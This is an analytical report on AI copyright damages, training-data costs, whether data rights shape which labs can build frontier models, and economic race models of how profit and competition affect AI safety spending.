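Copyright owners who refuse to sell may still win damages. Rijo reports that the publishers suing OpenAI and Microsoft in New York want an award for each article and have asserted rights in 10.8 million works. The first row of this table multiplies that number by the statutory limits and by the *Bartz* rate. The other rows use invented but plausible numbers to show how much the damages depend on which works a court counts.

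| Works that count | At $750 | At $3,000 (*Bartz*) | At $30,000 | At $150,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10.8 million | $8.1 billion | $32.4 billion | $324 billion | $1.62 trillion |
| 2.7 million, if a quarter were registered in time | $2.0 billion | $8.1 billion | $81 billion | $405 billion |
| 72,000, if each newspaper issue of 150 articles counts once | $54 million | $216 million | $2.2 billion | $10.8 billion |

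The highest figure is about 32 times OpenAI's annual revenue, and no court is likely to come near it.

The registration requirement would rule out statutory damages for many of the articles. Newspapers have long registered their printed issues in batches, but the Copyright Office offered no convenient way to register a constantly changing news website until 2024. Publishers probably missed the deadline for much of what they published only online. They could still seek their actual losses on those articles, but these losses would be hard to prove article by article.

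The rule that a compilation counts as one work could reduce the total even more, since a newspaper issue is a compilation of articles. In 2010 the Second Circuit, whose decisions bind Judge Stein, allowed one award per record album rather than one per song. In 2016 it allowed awards for individual songs that the owners had also sold separately. The publishers can argue that every article had its own web page, so readers could get it without the rest of the paper. OpenAI can argue that the publishers assembled and registered whole issues. In the example above, counting each article as a work would make the total 150 times as large as counting each issue, at the same rate per work.

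Training three generations of GPT on the same article does not triple the damages, and two companies that are jointly liable for the same infringement owe one award between them. The publishers must also show that they own each article, which may be difficult for pieces by freelancers or news agencies, and that the defendants copied it. OpenAI says two orders in 2026 have already narrowed the claims.

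Even after a court has settled the number of works, the damages for each one are hard to predict. In a music file-sharing case, a Minnesota jury in 2009 ordered Jammie Thomas-Rasset to pay $1.92 million for 24 songs. The judge cut the sum to $54,000, and an appeals court eventually set it at $222,000, or $9,250 a song.

### Why a threat that large leads to settlements

Before the *Bartz* settlement, lobbying and business groups warned a federal appeals court that possible damages of a trillion dollars would probably force Anthropic to settle, MLex reported. That figure is seven million downloads times $150,000. Once the parties had a list of 482,460 eligible books, the maximum fell to $72 billion for willful infringement and $14.5 billion otherwise, and the ordinary minimum fell to $362 million. Anthropic paid about 2% of the highest of these amounts, or about four times the lowest.

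Settling made sense for a company of Anthropic's size. Its 2025 revenue was nearly $4.6 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026), and paying the ordinary maximum in statutory damages would have taken three years of revenue at that level. Judge Alsup had already ruled that the pirated library was not fair use, and the company's request to break up the class action was still undecided when it settled.

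A win on appeal might have come too late. A company that wants to delay paying a judgment while it appeals usually has to post a bond for the full amount. In 1985 a Texas jury awarded the oil company Pennzoil more than $10 billion against Texaco. Texaco could not post the bond, filed for bankruptcy in 1987 and settled for $3 billion. An AI lab that depends on new investment could be in similar trouble as soon as a jury announced a verdict, even if a higher court later reduced it.

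The authors also had reasons to settle. They could have lost at trial or on appeal and received nothing. Martínez-Olguín warned that even a verdict of several billion dollars might be vulnerable, because some courts doubt that huge statutory awards to large classes satisfy constitutional due process.

The $3,000 rate now gives other copyright owners a starting point. Sony and Warner are suing Anthropic over what they describe as tens of thousands of pirated songs and want up to $150,000 for each, plus $25,000 wherever the company removed copyright information (Hong, 2026, *Sony and Warner Music sue Anthropic over alleged theft*). For 20,000 songs, the total would be $60 million at the *Bartz* rate and $3 billion at the maximum, not counting damages for the removed information. A separate group of music publishers is seeking $3 billion over sheet music and songbooks, according to Law360's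 *Music Publishers Fight To Keep $3B Anthropic IP Case Alive*.

These cases have weakened an advantage that Anthropic seemed to have bought. Before it filed to go public, analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence thought the company faced "significantly less legal uncertainty" over copyright than OpenAI (City AM's *OpenAI could face more hurdles for IPO than Anthropic*). Canadian news publishers have since sued Anthropic too, Tobitt reports. Copyright owners filed eight new lawsuits against AI companies in November 2026 alone (Harfield, 2026, *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*). A settlement that releases only past claims over listed works does little to discourage new lawsuits.

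### Data costs beside revenue and compute

Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with the authors was about a third of its annual revenue when it agreed to pay, and 9% of its revenue for the third quarter of 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of that year, so compute and infrastructure took 55% of revenue. The settlement would have covered about a month of that expense. By Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, Anthropic also had $131 billion in hand before it sold shares to the public.

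The *Bartz* settlement became less important as Anthropic's revenue grew because it was a fixed sum, whereas a royalty would have grown with revenue. Two per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter would be $340 million, or nearly $1.4 billion over a year at that pace, which is almost as much as the whole settlement. A lab that expects to grow quickly therefore has good reason to prefer a large one-off payment to even a modest share of its sales.

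OpenAI's known licences look smaller still. Its deals with News Corp, Dotdash Meredith and the two Indian groups come to roughly $74 million a year, about 0.15% of its annualised revenue. It has signed many other deals at undisclosed prices, including one with Reddit, but even a total ten times as high would be 1.5% of revenue. Cancelling all of these licences would hardly have changed OpenAI's third-quarter operating loss of $13.5 billion.

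Anthropic's accounts imply a loose upper limit on its data spending. Its revenue and adjusted profit for the third quarter imply costs of roughly $15 billion, of which compute took $9.9 billion. The remaining $5 billion or so covered salaries, marketing, cloud companies' commissions, lawyers and data, so data can hardly have been more than a fraction of that. By comparison, cutting compute costs by a tenth would have saved about $1 billion in the quarter.

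Anthropic's filing nevertheless lists copyright among the risks to investors. The company said it believes in good faith that its training is fair use, ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld reports. That belief could reduce damages, because a court is less likely to find wilful infringement by a company that reasonably thought it was acting lawfully, and without wilfulness the maximum award falls from $150,000 a work to $30,000. Anthropic also told investors that courts have yet to settle how the terms of open-source software licences apply to training. This matters because Anthropic earns most of its money from programming, and programmers release much of the world's public code under such licences.

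The human authorship rule's financial effect is harder to see in a lab's accounts. If a film studio decides against using Claude because it could not own the copyright in the result, Anthropic records no expense, and nobody can tell the lost sale from one that would never have happened. Evidence of the effect still comes from how customers behave.

### What the text would cost to write

While all these comparisons start from what labs have paid, Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM Should Be Its Training Data*, estimated what it would have cost to pay people to write the training data from scratch for 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. Even at wages they considered very low, the writing would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as the computation used to train each model. They concluded that paying the people who produced the data should be the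 largest expense in building a model.

Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, or some 11 trillion words. People typing 30 words a minute would need about 6 billion hours to produce that much text, and at $5 an hour they would earn $31 billion. Training the model took about 31 million hours of chip time on Nvidia H100s, which would cost $62 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. By this rough calculation, producing the text would cost 500 times as much as training the model on it. The real labour was greater, because typing speed leaves out the time people spend thinking, researching and revising.

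The estimate is a good measure of how much human work the labs rely on, but not of what they would owe in a market. Almost all the writers had other reasons to write. A novelist hoped to sell books, a programmer wanted help with a bug, and a reporter's employer sold subscriptions and advertising. Many readers and businesses can use the same text without using it up, so no one user normally pays the full cost of producing it. A reader pays $15 for a novel that took two years to write. If ten labs split the $31 billion, each would owe $3.1 billion and could reuse the text for every later model.

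Lutes's reasoning implies a lower figure for old text. If the purpose of payment is to get new work made, paying today's wages for a forum post from 2011 achieves nothing, because the post already exists. One counterargument is that this reasoning would justify taking almost any finished work for free, and that people who expect such treatment will write less. That concern motivates Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's model, and it is strongest for news, which people have to keep producing.

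The comparison with computing costs is also out of date. Kandpal and Raffel counted only the computation that trained each model. Labs spend far more than that on experiments, failed attempts and running models for customers, and that spending has grown enormously since 2024. The $31 billion for Llama's text is less than the $34 billion OpenAI spent in total in 2025, and about 3% of the $895 billion Anthropic has committed, nearly all of it to compute.

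Labs do pay people to write new text. Mercor, a company that recruits doctors, lawyers, programmers and other specialists to write and grade examples for AI developers, said in October 2025 that it was paying them more than $1.5 million a day, at an average of about $85 an hour. That is roughly $550 million a year through one supplier, about eleven times what OpenAI pays News Corp. These specialists can refuse to work without pay, but an author whose book is already on sale has only copyright to rely on for payment when labs train on it.

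## Whether data rights decide who can build the strongest models

The price of computing power limits how many companies can build the strongest models far more than copyright does. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI, so a licence bill of $1 billion a year would add only 2%. A small company could not pay that bill, but it might still compete if it could build a good enough model without the licensed text. Researchers have tested this by training models on different collections of text, though nearly all the models were small.

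### The cost of computing power

A lab's final training run, the one that produces the model it releases, has become much more expensive. Epoch AI estimated that the cost of hardware and energy for the largest runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 each year since 2016, and that a single run would cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued. Growth has since been a little slower. By July 2026 the most expensive run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4's had in 2023, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*.

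The final run is a small part of the bill. Before it, a lab pays for experiments, for generating artificial training text and for models it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the split for OpenAI and two Chinese developers that had published their accounts:

| Company and period | Spending on research computing | Share spent on final runs |
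|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

OpenAI spent about 35 times as much as MiniMax. A company that follows the leaders can skip many failed experiments because it can see what worked. MiniMax's high share of spending on final runs fits that explanation, but Z.ai's share does not, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question. A follower can evidently build a useful model on a small fraction of a leader's budget. Overtaking the leader is harder because it requires paying for experiments that nobody has done yet.

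Most of the money for data centres comes from a few very large companies. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to make more than $720 billion in capital investments in 2026, nearly three times the figure two years earlier (Chang 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*). They spent $210 billion of it in the third quarter alone (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). Labs without their own data centres rent from these companies and others. Anthropic's spending on computing is quadrupling each year and OpenAI's is tripling, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Estimates of Anthropic's future commitments include up to $567 billion (Forlini 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*), roughly $800 billion (Mowshowitz) and $895 billion (other reports), and even the lowest is almost 400 times the *Bartz* settlement.

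These costs have not closed the market completely. OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so a newcomer with enough money could rent some of the rest. Anthropic, which started in 2021, rented its computers, and by the third quarter of 2026 it reported more revenue than OpenAI despite having far less computing power in 2025. A newcomer mainly needs investors who will pay for years of losses. Copyright can affect whether they invest, as Ross found when it could not raise money during its lawsuit.

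### What pirated books add

In *Cloze Encounters*, Jia and Nagaraj (2025) studied whether commercial models had learned from Books3, a collection of about 195,000 pirated books, and how much difference that made.

The study covered 12,916 books, about half of them in Books3. From each book, the researchers took up to 100 short passages containing a single name, deleted the name and asked the model to supply it. One passage, from Rick Riordan's children's novel *The Lightning Thief*, described somebody pulling his feet up onto a branch, and the answer was Grover. People who try similar questions without having read the book get essentially none right.

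Simply comparing books inside and outside Books3 could mislead, because those inside might be more famous and a model might know them from reviews. Jia and Nagaraj therefore used publication year as an instrumental variable. The programmer who compiled Books3 used a pirate library that held many books from 2012 to 2020 and few later ones, so a book's publication year predicts whether it is in Books3. If the year has no other effect on what a model knows about a book, once popularity is taken into account, differences between years show the effect of inclusion.

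A book's inclusion in Books3 gave GPT-3.5 Turbo 2.8 more correct answers per hundred and GPT-4o 2.3 more, gains of 23% and 21% on their average scores. Claude, Gemini and a large Llama model gained 7% to 9%, and the smallest Llama model did not gain. Including obscure books helped more than including popular ones, probably because the web already contains many quotations from bestsellers and summaries of them.

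The method assumes that a book's publication year affects the models' results only through whether the book is in Books3, which may not be true. A book from 2022 had less time to be reviewed and quoted before the labs gathered their text, which would make Books3 look more important than it was. The choice of books could also make Books3 look less important, because Jia and Nagaraj got the text from LibGen, another pirate library, and the labs could have trained on the comparison books too.

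In *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, Sag objects that the test measures memory of particular books, which is what earlier researchers had used it for. A model that remembers particular books is not necessarily better at translating a letter or summarising a report. He is right, and Jia and Nagaraj also call the test narrow. Their results show that a little-known book is hard to replace if a lab wants its model to know that book, but not that a lab without Books3 would have a weaker model for programming or office work. Sag's point could hurt the labs' case in court, because a company that gains little from pirated books has a weaker claim that it needed to copy them.

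### Training on openly licensed text

In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) tried to train language models without unlicensed text. They collected eight terabytes of text from 30 sources that were out of copyright or openly licensed, including court decisions, patents, old books, research papers, Wikipedia and open-source code. They then trained two models with 7 billion parameters, one on one trillion tokens and the other on two trillion.

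On more than half the tests, the first model beat models of the same size trained on the same amount of ordinary web text. It did particularly well at programming but worse on questions about everyday activities, perhaps because the collection has few personal blogs or pages about hobbies and sports. The second model performed about as well as Meta's Llama 2 of the same size.

These rivals were already old, and developers have since become better at picking useful pages from the web. A newer comparison is less favorable. In *open-sci-ref-0.02*, Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, changing only the collection the text came from. The table gives the average share of correct answers, first over all eleven tests and then without the two where practice at answering questions helps most.

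| Training text | Licensing | All 11 tests | Without the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Web pages, mostly unlicensed | 57% | 64% |
| MixtureVitae | Mostly permissive, with much AI-generated text | 56% | 59% |
| Common Pile, filtered | Open licences only | 50% | 56% |
| Common Corpus, English part | Open licences only | 47% | 53% |

The model trained on the Common Pile scored seven points lower than the one trained on ordinary web pages. The gap matters, but a company could close much of it with more computing power or better data selection. Nezhurina and colleagues concluded that the training data's licence alone does not predict how good a model will be.

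The amount of text is a bigger problem. Kandpal and colleagues had to use some sources up to six times to reach a trillion tokens, and up to 16 times to reach two trillion. A model learns less each time it sees the same text. Alibaba trained a model of similar size, Qwen3 8B, on 36 trillion tokens, and it beat both of their models on most tests.

Openly licensed text is free to everyone. If courts banned unlicensed training, a start-up could still download the Common Pile as easily as Google could. The richer company's advantage would come from whatever other data it could afford.

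### Respecting opt-outs

European law lets a lab train on web pages unless the owner objects. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) measured how much performance a model loses when its developer obeys those objections, which they called the data compliance gap. They removed from the FineWeb-Edu collection every site whose owner had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025, which cut the text by 8%. They then trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters each, one on the full collection and one on the reduced version.

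A model trained on the full collection averaged 42.5% on ten general tests, and one trained on the reduced collection averaged 42.8%, a difference small enough to be chance. Also removing 1,158 news publishers cut another 4% of the text and left the score at 42.6%. The model trained on the reduced collection was worse at recalling facts from tables and lists, and easier to mislead with false statements.

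Medicine was an exception. Fan and colleagues trained a model on 1.6 trillion tokens of permitted text, then continued training it with and without medical sites that had opted out. Including those sites raised the score on biomedical research questions from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on a set of health and science claims from 44.5% to 46.9%. A few medical publishers may therefore have more bargaining power than a newspaper.

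News mattered little partly because other sites republish it. The cleaned collection still contained many *New York Times* articles from such sites, and the share of documents with a long passage matching the newspaper's site fell by only a quarter. So the experiment is a fair test of obeying robots.txt but a poor test of requiring every copyright owner's consent. Under that rule, a lab would also have to remove the republished articles and the work of millions of people who never objected.

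Other European projects have gone further. *Apertus* (2025), a Swiss open model project, also applied new opt-outs to text collected years earlier, and lost a larger share of its English text than of its text in other languages. It found that sites blocked OpenAI's crawler more often than any other. The Dutch *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) left out most of Common Crawl because EU law lets sites object in machine-readable ways other than robots.txt, and a collection that checks only robots.txt may miss those objections.

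### From small models to large ones

These experiments all used models much smaller than current frontier models, and there are reasons to think the results could shift in either direction at frontier scale.

Larger models retain more of their training data. The Books3 effect appeared in the larger Llama model but not the smallest one, and the gaps between most of Nezhurina and colleagues' collections widened as their models grew. Fan and colleagues say of their own results that a small model may score the same with or without a medical journal because it lacks the capacity to retain the details.

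MixtureVitae, by contrast, rose from eighth of nine collections for models with 130 million parameters to fourth for models more than ten times that size. Testing only small models would have made it look like a poor choice.

The tests also leave out much of what labs now sell. They are mostly multiple-choice questions given to models that have not yet been trained on problems with checkable answers. Copyright in books and newspapers does little to restrict that later training. Losing access to unlicensed text would probably hurt a model's knowledge of recent events, medicine and little-known books more than its ability to fix software.

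Text in smaller languages may be harder to replace, because a publisher in Oslo owns a larger share of the good text in Norwegian than a publisher in New York owns of the good text in English. In *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024) found that adding books and newspapers tended to improve Norwegian models, although adding fiction seemed to make them worse.

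### Platforms, search engines and exclusive deals

Some companies have rights to training data that their competitors lack. Meta can train on public posts from Facebook and Instagram, xAI on posts from X, and Google on YouTube videos, because users accept terms that license their posts to the platform. A stricter copyright rule would increase this advantage, since competitors could no longer copy the public posts. A lab with hundreds of millions of chatbot users can also learn from their private conversations, and no ruling on fair use would give a newcomer access to them.

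So far, owning a platform has not decided who leads. OpenAI and Anthropic began without a social network or a search engine, and Meta, which has far more personal posts than either, has not overtaken them.

Google's search crawler gives it a different advantage, because publishers depend on appearing in its results. A setting called Google-Extended lets sites stay in search while refusing to have their pages used to train Google's Gemini models. It doesn't cover the AI summaries in search results, which are the subject of Penske Media's lawsuit. Competition authorities could separate search indexing from use in AI summaries without any change to copyright law.

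Exclusive licences would be a more direct barrier, but the best-known sellers, such as News Corp and Reddit, have each sold to more than one lab. Fan and colleagues' results suggest that an exclusive deal with one newspaper would withhold little from a rival, whose models could learn the same facts from other sites. An exclusive deal covering a large part of medical publishing would be a bigger barrier.

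An ordinary licence can be too expensive for a small company. The $60 million a year that Google reportedly pays for Reddit's data equals 43% of what MiniMax spent on research computing over twelve months, and about 0.1% of OpenAI's computing budget for 2026. This is the best evidence that data rights could affect how concentrated the AI industry is, but it applies to companies well behind the frontier, which may be the ones that keep prices down. MiniMax could still choose to train its models without Reddit's data.

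### Synthetic data

A developer that cannot use people's writing can instead train on text written by a model, known as synthetic data. It works best for material a computer can check, such as code and equations. The MixtureVitae dataset performed almost as well as ordinary web text partly because it contains a lot of synthetic mathematics, code and question answering. According to *MixtureVitae* (2025), the datasets that produce the highest scores still rely on unlicensed text.

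Synthetic text costs little to generate. At the $2.19 per million tokens that DeepSeek charged for R1, a trillion tokens would cost about $2.2 million, which MiniMax could easily afford. Unlike OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms, DeepSeek's licence also lets developers train other models on R1's answers.

Kandpal and colleagues left synthetic text out of the Common Pile because nobody has established whether a developer can freely license the output of a model trained on unlicensed works. In the United States, the human authorship rule makes such text easier to use, since there is usually no copyright in it to infringe. But a court that found the original training unlawful might also restrict what the developer made with the model.

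If courts banned only future unlicensed training, established labs could use their existing models to generate training text for new ones. A newcomer could do much the same with an open-weight model, which would reduce the established labs' advantage. Neither could get recent news this way.

### Comparing countries

The countries with the most permissive training law don't have the strongest labs, which suggests that permissive law doesn't produce strong models. The table uses Epoch AI's list of the five labs with the most computing power in late 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceXAI.

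| Jurisdiction | Commercial training without permission | Position of its developers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Unsettled, and depends on fair use | Home to the owners of all five labs |
| European Union | Allowed unless the owner opts out | None of the five |
| Japan | Broadly allowed since 2019, unless it would unreasonably harm the owner | None of the five |
| China | No general exception, and 2023 rules tell developers to respect intellectual property | None of the five, but the strongest open-weight models |

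Japan had one of the world's clearest permissions to train on copyrighted works almost four years before ChatGPT appeared, but no Japanese company is among the leading AI developers. China's written rule is stricter, yet its developers are the closest challengers to the American labs. At most, this shows that permission to train is not enough by itself to produce the strongest models.

The comparison can't isolate the effect of the law, because the four places differ in almost everything else that matters. All four companies behind the $720 billion of investment are American. US export rules limit the chips that Chinese developers can buy. China and the United States have large domestic markets, and far more of the web is in English than in Japanese. Four cases are too few to separate these influences statistically.

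Developers may also not act on the law as written. American labs built their early models before any court had ruled on generative AI, so they relied on their belief that they would win or could afford to lose. A Chinese developer may give little weight to a rule if it doesn't expect copyright owners to enforce it. A government with weak AI companies may also loosen its rules to help them, so permissive law would be associated with weak companies even if it helped them.

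Companies also don't have to train models where they are based. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but can use Google's data centres in other countries. Training abroad was a problem for Getty when it sued Stability AI in London. A country's ban on unlicensed training may therefore move the training abroad without changing who builds the models.

A change in one country's law would be a better test. If Judge Stein ruled against OpenAI and higher courts agreed, economists could check whether the number of American start-ups training their own models fell relative to countries whose law had not changed. They would still have to account for changes in chip prices and investor sentiment over the same months.

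## What economic theory says about profit, rivalry and safety spending

Economic theories disagree about what would happen to safety if copyright rulings changed a frontier lab's profits or the number of its competitors. Some imply that a poorer lab would cut its safety work, and others that it would race less because there would be less to win.

### A contest for a prize

Suppose n identical labs compete for a prize worth V, such as the profit from having the best model for a few years. Each lab spends money to move faster, and its chance of winning equals its share of everything the labs spend. A lab that spends x while its rivals together spend y expects to make

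Vx / (x + y) − x

The lab keeps adding money until one more dollar raises its expected winnings by only a dollar. Identical labs all end up spending V(n − 1)/n², and each keeps V/n² on average. For a prize of 100, the figures are:

| Labs | Each spends | All spend | Each keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 75 | 6.25 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |

Halving the prize halves every amount in the table but doesn't change the proportions, because those depend on the number of labs. With two labs, each spends a dollar on racing for every dollar it keeps, and with five, each spends four.

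Weak ownership of outputs lowers the prize, V, through lost sales and distillation. Costly data licences may reduce the number of competing labs, n, although labs can probably replace much of the licensed text. If each of five labs had to pay a flat fee of 5, all would expect to lose money and one would leave. The other four would then make 1.25 each. A royalty on the winner's sales would instead act like a smaller prize.

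The contest model so far leaves out safety. Each lab's profit matters if labs fund safety from it, and total spending matters if racing causes accidents. Going from five labs to two looks better on both counts, since each lab's profit rises from 4 to 25 and total spending falls from 80 to 50. Halving the prize cuts both profit and total spending, so it would hurt safety through the first effect and help it through the second.

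### The case for large profits

A lab with comfortable profits can afford safety work, while one struggling to pay for its next training run may cut whatever customers don't notice. On this theory, weak copyright in outputs and high licence fees both make AI more dangerous by reducing labs' profits.

A company that cared only about money would fund any safety project that earned back its cost, borrowing if necessary, and reject the rest however rich it was. Profits affect safety spending if investors won't lend for safety work, or if the people running the lab want more safety than the market rewards. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, treats the second condition as realistic and assumes purely profit-seeking companies only to study a worst case.

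Future profits can also make a lab cautious by giving it more to lose. A lab that expects to earn billions for decades would lose that income if a disaster closed it down, so it has more reason to avoid risks than a lab close to bankruptcy.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) partly supports the idea. The firms in its model divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it lowers the risk of catastrophe when there are few firms and raises it once their number passes a critical level. Beyond that level, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*,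 Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

If this model is right, lost profit threatens safety mainly in a concentrated industry. It is hard to tell which side of the critical number today's labs are on, because that number depends on the value of winning and the danger of disaster, and nobody can measure either with confidence.

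Licence fees raise costs, and the effect of costs on safety can also go either way. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled labs that buy computing power and split it between performance (p) and safety (s):

p = B · Xₚ^β

s = A · Xₛ^α / p^θ

Xₚ and Xₛ are the amounts of computing power a lab devotes to each, A and B are constants, and α and β measure how well each kind of work scales. θ measures how much harder a more capable model is to make safe. The variable s is the odds that the lab avoids a disaster, so s = 9 means a 90% chance of avoiding one.

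Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and higher prices make a lab halve both amounts of computing power. If θ is 0.5, its chance of avoiding a disaster falls from 90% to about 88%. If θ is 1.5, the chance rises to about 91%, because the weaker model is much easier to make safe. Jensen and colleagues found that, for identical labs, a more expensive input improves safety if and only if θ is greater than α/β. A licence fee that grew with the amount of training text would raise input costs in this way, but labs spend so little on data compared with computing that the effect on safety would be small either way.

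### The case for a smaller prize

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a much-cited model of an AI race in which the prize itself creates the danger. In the model, n teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, defined as capability minus safety level, wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

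A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e. Armstrong and colleagues call e enmity. It ranges from 0 for a team that doesn't care who wins to 1 for a team that finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Reducing safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. The cost is ε/n, because the team wins one time in n and then runs the extra risk. The gain and the cost balance when

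s = μ / (en)

or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. With five teams, μ of 1.5 and enmity of 1, s is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. Halving enmity cuts the chance to 40%.

In a commercial race, enmity is roughly what a lab loses when a rival wins. A lab loses less if it can soon distil the winner's model, so weak appropriability should make the race safer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same race model to study another way to reduce this loss, in which firms promise in advance to share their profits if they win. Askell and colleagues likewise expect less corner-cutting if being first brings little advantage, and note that late entrants to a market often do better than the first.

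Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates the prize for leading from the value that every surviving lab keeps. The model covers a "takeoff" period, from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A lab accepts another month's delay only if that month reduces the accumulated danger of catastrophe by at least

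Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of labs and r is the monthly rate at which they discount future income. κ measures how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With Gan's numbers, the threshold is about 8.3% a month for three competing labs. If a common rule set one pace for all three, the threshold would be 0.25%.

When π falls from a half to a quarter, the share of computing power that labs put into making models more capable falls from 50% to 8%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%. Halving both the prize and the labs' ordinary business changes nothing, because π stays the same. The two copyright-related losses could therefore affect the race differently. Distillation mainly erodes the leader's advantage, so on Gan's assumptions it should slow the race. The human authorship rule limits what every lab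 can charge, whether or not it leads, so it should make little difference.

These percentages illustrate a scenario rather than estimate real risks. Gan took the 75% from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that three labs would put half their computing power into research. The model fixes safety work at 5% of computing power and leaves out revenue from customers. Lost profit therefore can't reduce safety spending in the model, so it can't test the case for large profits.

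Easy copying could also delay development by making firms reluctant to go first. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that firms may delay entering the market to learn from their rivals' experiments. Where moving first brings an advantage, the same firms may release their systems too early. A distiller has more reason than most to wait because it needs another lab's model to learn from.

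### The number of labs

Adding competitors makes the race more dangerous in most of these models. With the same numbers as before and enmity of 1, the chance of disaster in Armstrong and colleagues' model rises from 25% with two teams to 70% with five. With more teams, each has a smaller chance of winning, so a team that cuts corners is less likely to be the one whose project goes wrong.

For Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, the problem is how firms use a fixed pool of resources. Splitting the pool among more firms moves a larger part of it from safety to speed. Gan instead gives every lab its own computing power, and gets these results:

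| Labs | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Going from two labs to three adds 22 percentage points, and going from three to four adds only 6. With four labs, everything except the fixed 5% for safety already goes into research, so the labs can't race any harder. In this model, licence fees that removed one lab out of five would bring no improvement, but a merger that left two would make a large difference.

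Armstrong and colleagues also found an exception in which adding teams makes disaster less likely. In this case, each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', capability matters much more than corner-cutting (μ of 5), and enmity is 0.5. The chance of disaster is then about 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks, and a larger field is more likely to include a strong team that wins safely.

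More competitors don't always mean faster innovation either. In *Competition and Innovation*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) found that patenting by British companies rose with competition up to a point and then fell. They argued that evenly matched firms innovate to get ahead of each other, while intense competition leaves a firm that is behind with too little profit to make catching up worthwhile. In the worked contest, each lab spends most when there are two labs, although total spending keeps rising as more labs join. Neither result covers safety directly, but both are reasons not to assume that a newcomer speeds up everyone else.

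With few labs, one company's restraint might persuade the others to slow down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when one firm convincingly commits to caution, its rivals become more cautious. Gan estimates a modest benefit. When one of three labs almost stops capability research, the other two reduce the share of computing power they spend on it only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, compared with 6% under a rule that binds all three.

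### When safer methods encourage more risk

Even if a lab spends its profits on safety research, that spending may speed up the race. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains a model by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe in which a company can accept more risk in return for a more capable system. When researchers find a cheaper way to make systems safe, the company can either keep its system as it is, at lower risk, or build a more capable one at the old level of risk.

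Competition pushes companies towards more capable systems, which can cancel the entire safety benefit. Economists call this risk compensation. With seat belts, it usually cancels only part of the gain.

The effect disappears when companies already operate at the highest performance they can practically reach. A safety advance then reduces risk because they can't use it to raise performance further. Small safety advances may therefore help most when companies are reckless, and less when they are moderately careful and still have room to raise performance.

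Gan's model estimates how much risk compensation offsets gains in safety. If safety research became 25% more productive and labs kept to their old pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. Because the labs speed up in response, it falls only to 66%. At higher levels of productivity, the faster race similarly cancels between a quarter and a third of the gain. On these numbers, most of the risk reduction from profitable labs' safety spending would remain.

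### Safety that customers buy

Customers pay for some kinds of safety, so it isn't purely a cost. A company that uses a model to answer customers' questions doesn't want it to insult them or invent a refund policy. If buyers can tell which model is safer, a lab can charge more for a safer one, and competition improves safety just as it improves other qualities. Askell and colleagues add that unsafe products damage a company's reputation and invite lawsuits and regulation.

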